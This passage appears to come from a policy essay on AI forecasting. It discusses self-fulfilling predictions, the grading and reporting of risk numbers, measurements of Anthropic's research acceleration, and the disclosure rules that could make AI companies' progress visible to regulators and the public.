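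The complaint that work on future AI takes resources from present problems is less serious when the two kinds of work overlap. An official who learns to test whether a model can break into computer networks is preparing for more dangerous systems and also helping to protect hospitals and banks today. According to the RAND study, planning for difficult scenarios often produces tools that are useful in easier ones. Research on controlling a system far more intelligent than people has less immediate use, so its supporters have to defend it mainly by the size of the future risk. The complaint is strongest against such research and against the claim that possible catastrophes justify almost any amount of spending.

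### Forecasts that affect what they predict

A forecast about AI can change what AI companies do. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a baseline for planning in the semiconductor industry. Gordon Moore remarked that it became more or less self-fulfilling, because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep up. A confident prediction of superintelligence by 2027 could likewise attract investment and lead rivals to hurry. Einstein's warning about a German bomb helped start an American program that continued after the German threat had disappeared.

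But forecasts can also persuade people to slow down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that on September 12, 2026, Amodei responded to growing concern about runaway AI by calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The call had no obvious effect on his own company, which METR found at the time was progressing about twice as fast as before.

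Silence from outsiders would do little to stop a race, since the companies can see their own results and have the most to gain from them. It would mainly leave regulators and the public less prepared. A forecast is more dangerous when it includes practical details about how to speed up research, which Anthropic said it wanted to keep from its rivals.

These effects also make forecasts harder to grade. Suppose Lars predicts a 40% chance of a serious AI accident next year, and the warning leads companies to improve their controls. If no accident happens, Lars gets a Brier score of 0.16, while someone who ignored the danger and said 0% gets a perfect score of 0. Lars could avoid this by giving one probability with the new controls and another without them, but only one of the two could be graded.

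### Numbers that look firmer than they are

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that experts put precise-looking numbers on vague fears, and that officials then reduce those numbers to vague fears again. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI causing doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would have required a figure about a thousand times lower before calling someone a techno-optimist.

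The example also shows why numbers are useful. If Khan had said only that she was optimistic, listeners would have assumed she thought the danger was tiny. The number revealed the misunderstanding, even though it may have been only a guess.

Measured figures are also reported without their limits. Chan and Huamani open by stating that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, and mention the restriction to well-specified tasks only later in the article. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 that Lorica points out matters for a threshold of exactly 2 because it includes accelerations well below and well above that threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed it by July 15. Cotra concluded in early November that it had.

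A company or assessor can reduce the problem by publishing the range and the method along with the central estimate. Newspapers will still prefer a simple figure like "twice as fast", so an official who has to act on the number should read the original publication.

### Rules for disclosure

Many of these disputes would be easier to settle if companies had to release more of what they know. Chan and Huamani write that details about AI and its risks have come mainly from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish regular risk reports, with redactions. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI welcomes these reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

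California's SB 53, signed in 2025, already requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents to the state, and send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. But companies can redact trade secrets from what they publish, so the law would not necessarily reveal why research is speeding up.

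The public has learned a surprising amount from rules meant to protect investors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78 each, or roughly $60 billion in total, and US law requires a company making such an offer to describe its main risks. People learned of the threshold decision from this filing. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that stays private does not have to file such a document.

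Lawmakers in Congress have proposed the Frontier Act, and a draft bill by Anthropic leaked in October 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the draft stronger than the Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz doubts that the draft would clearly be better than no new law, because it would override so much state law. Such a federal law could leave the public knowing less if it replaced state disclosure rules with weaker ones.

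Sarma and colleagues propose that companies keep standardized records of how much of their research AI does, and share the figures with regulators or a trusted group of evaluators. The records could include how many experiments AI agents run, how long the experiments last, how often the agents make mistakes and which research problems people give them. A company that was the only one to disclose these figures might help its rivals or attract regulation, so each has a reason to wait for the others. A law requiring all of them to disclose would remove much of that disadvantage.

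Regulators could examine the details in confidence and publish only their conclusions. Readers would still depend on someone else's judgment, as they do with METR. But METR needs each company's permission and could lose access if it criticizes redactions, whereas a regulator with a legal right to the data could ask for whatever it needed. Publishing even a few totals would help. For example, if Anthropic had to report how fast its research computing power grew, outsiders could check Tadepalli's claim that added chips explain much of the company's acceleration. Disclosure rules couldn't reveal how fast AI would improve without human researchers, because no company knows yet.
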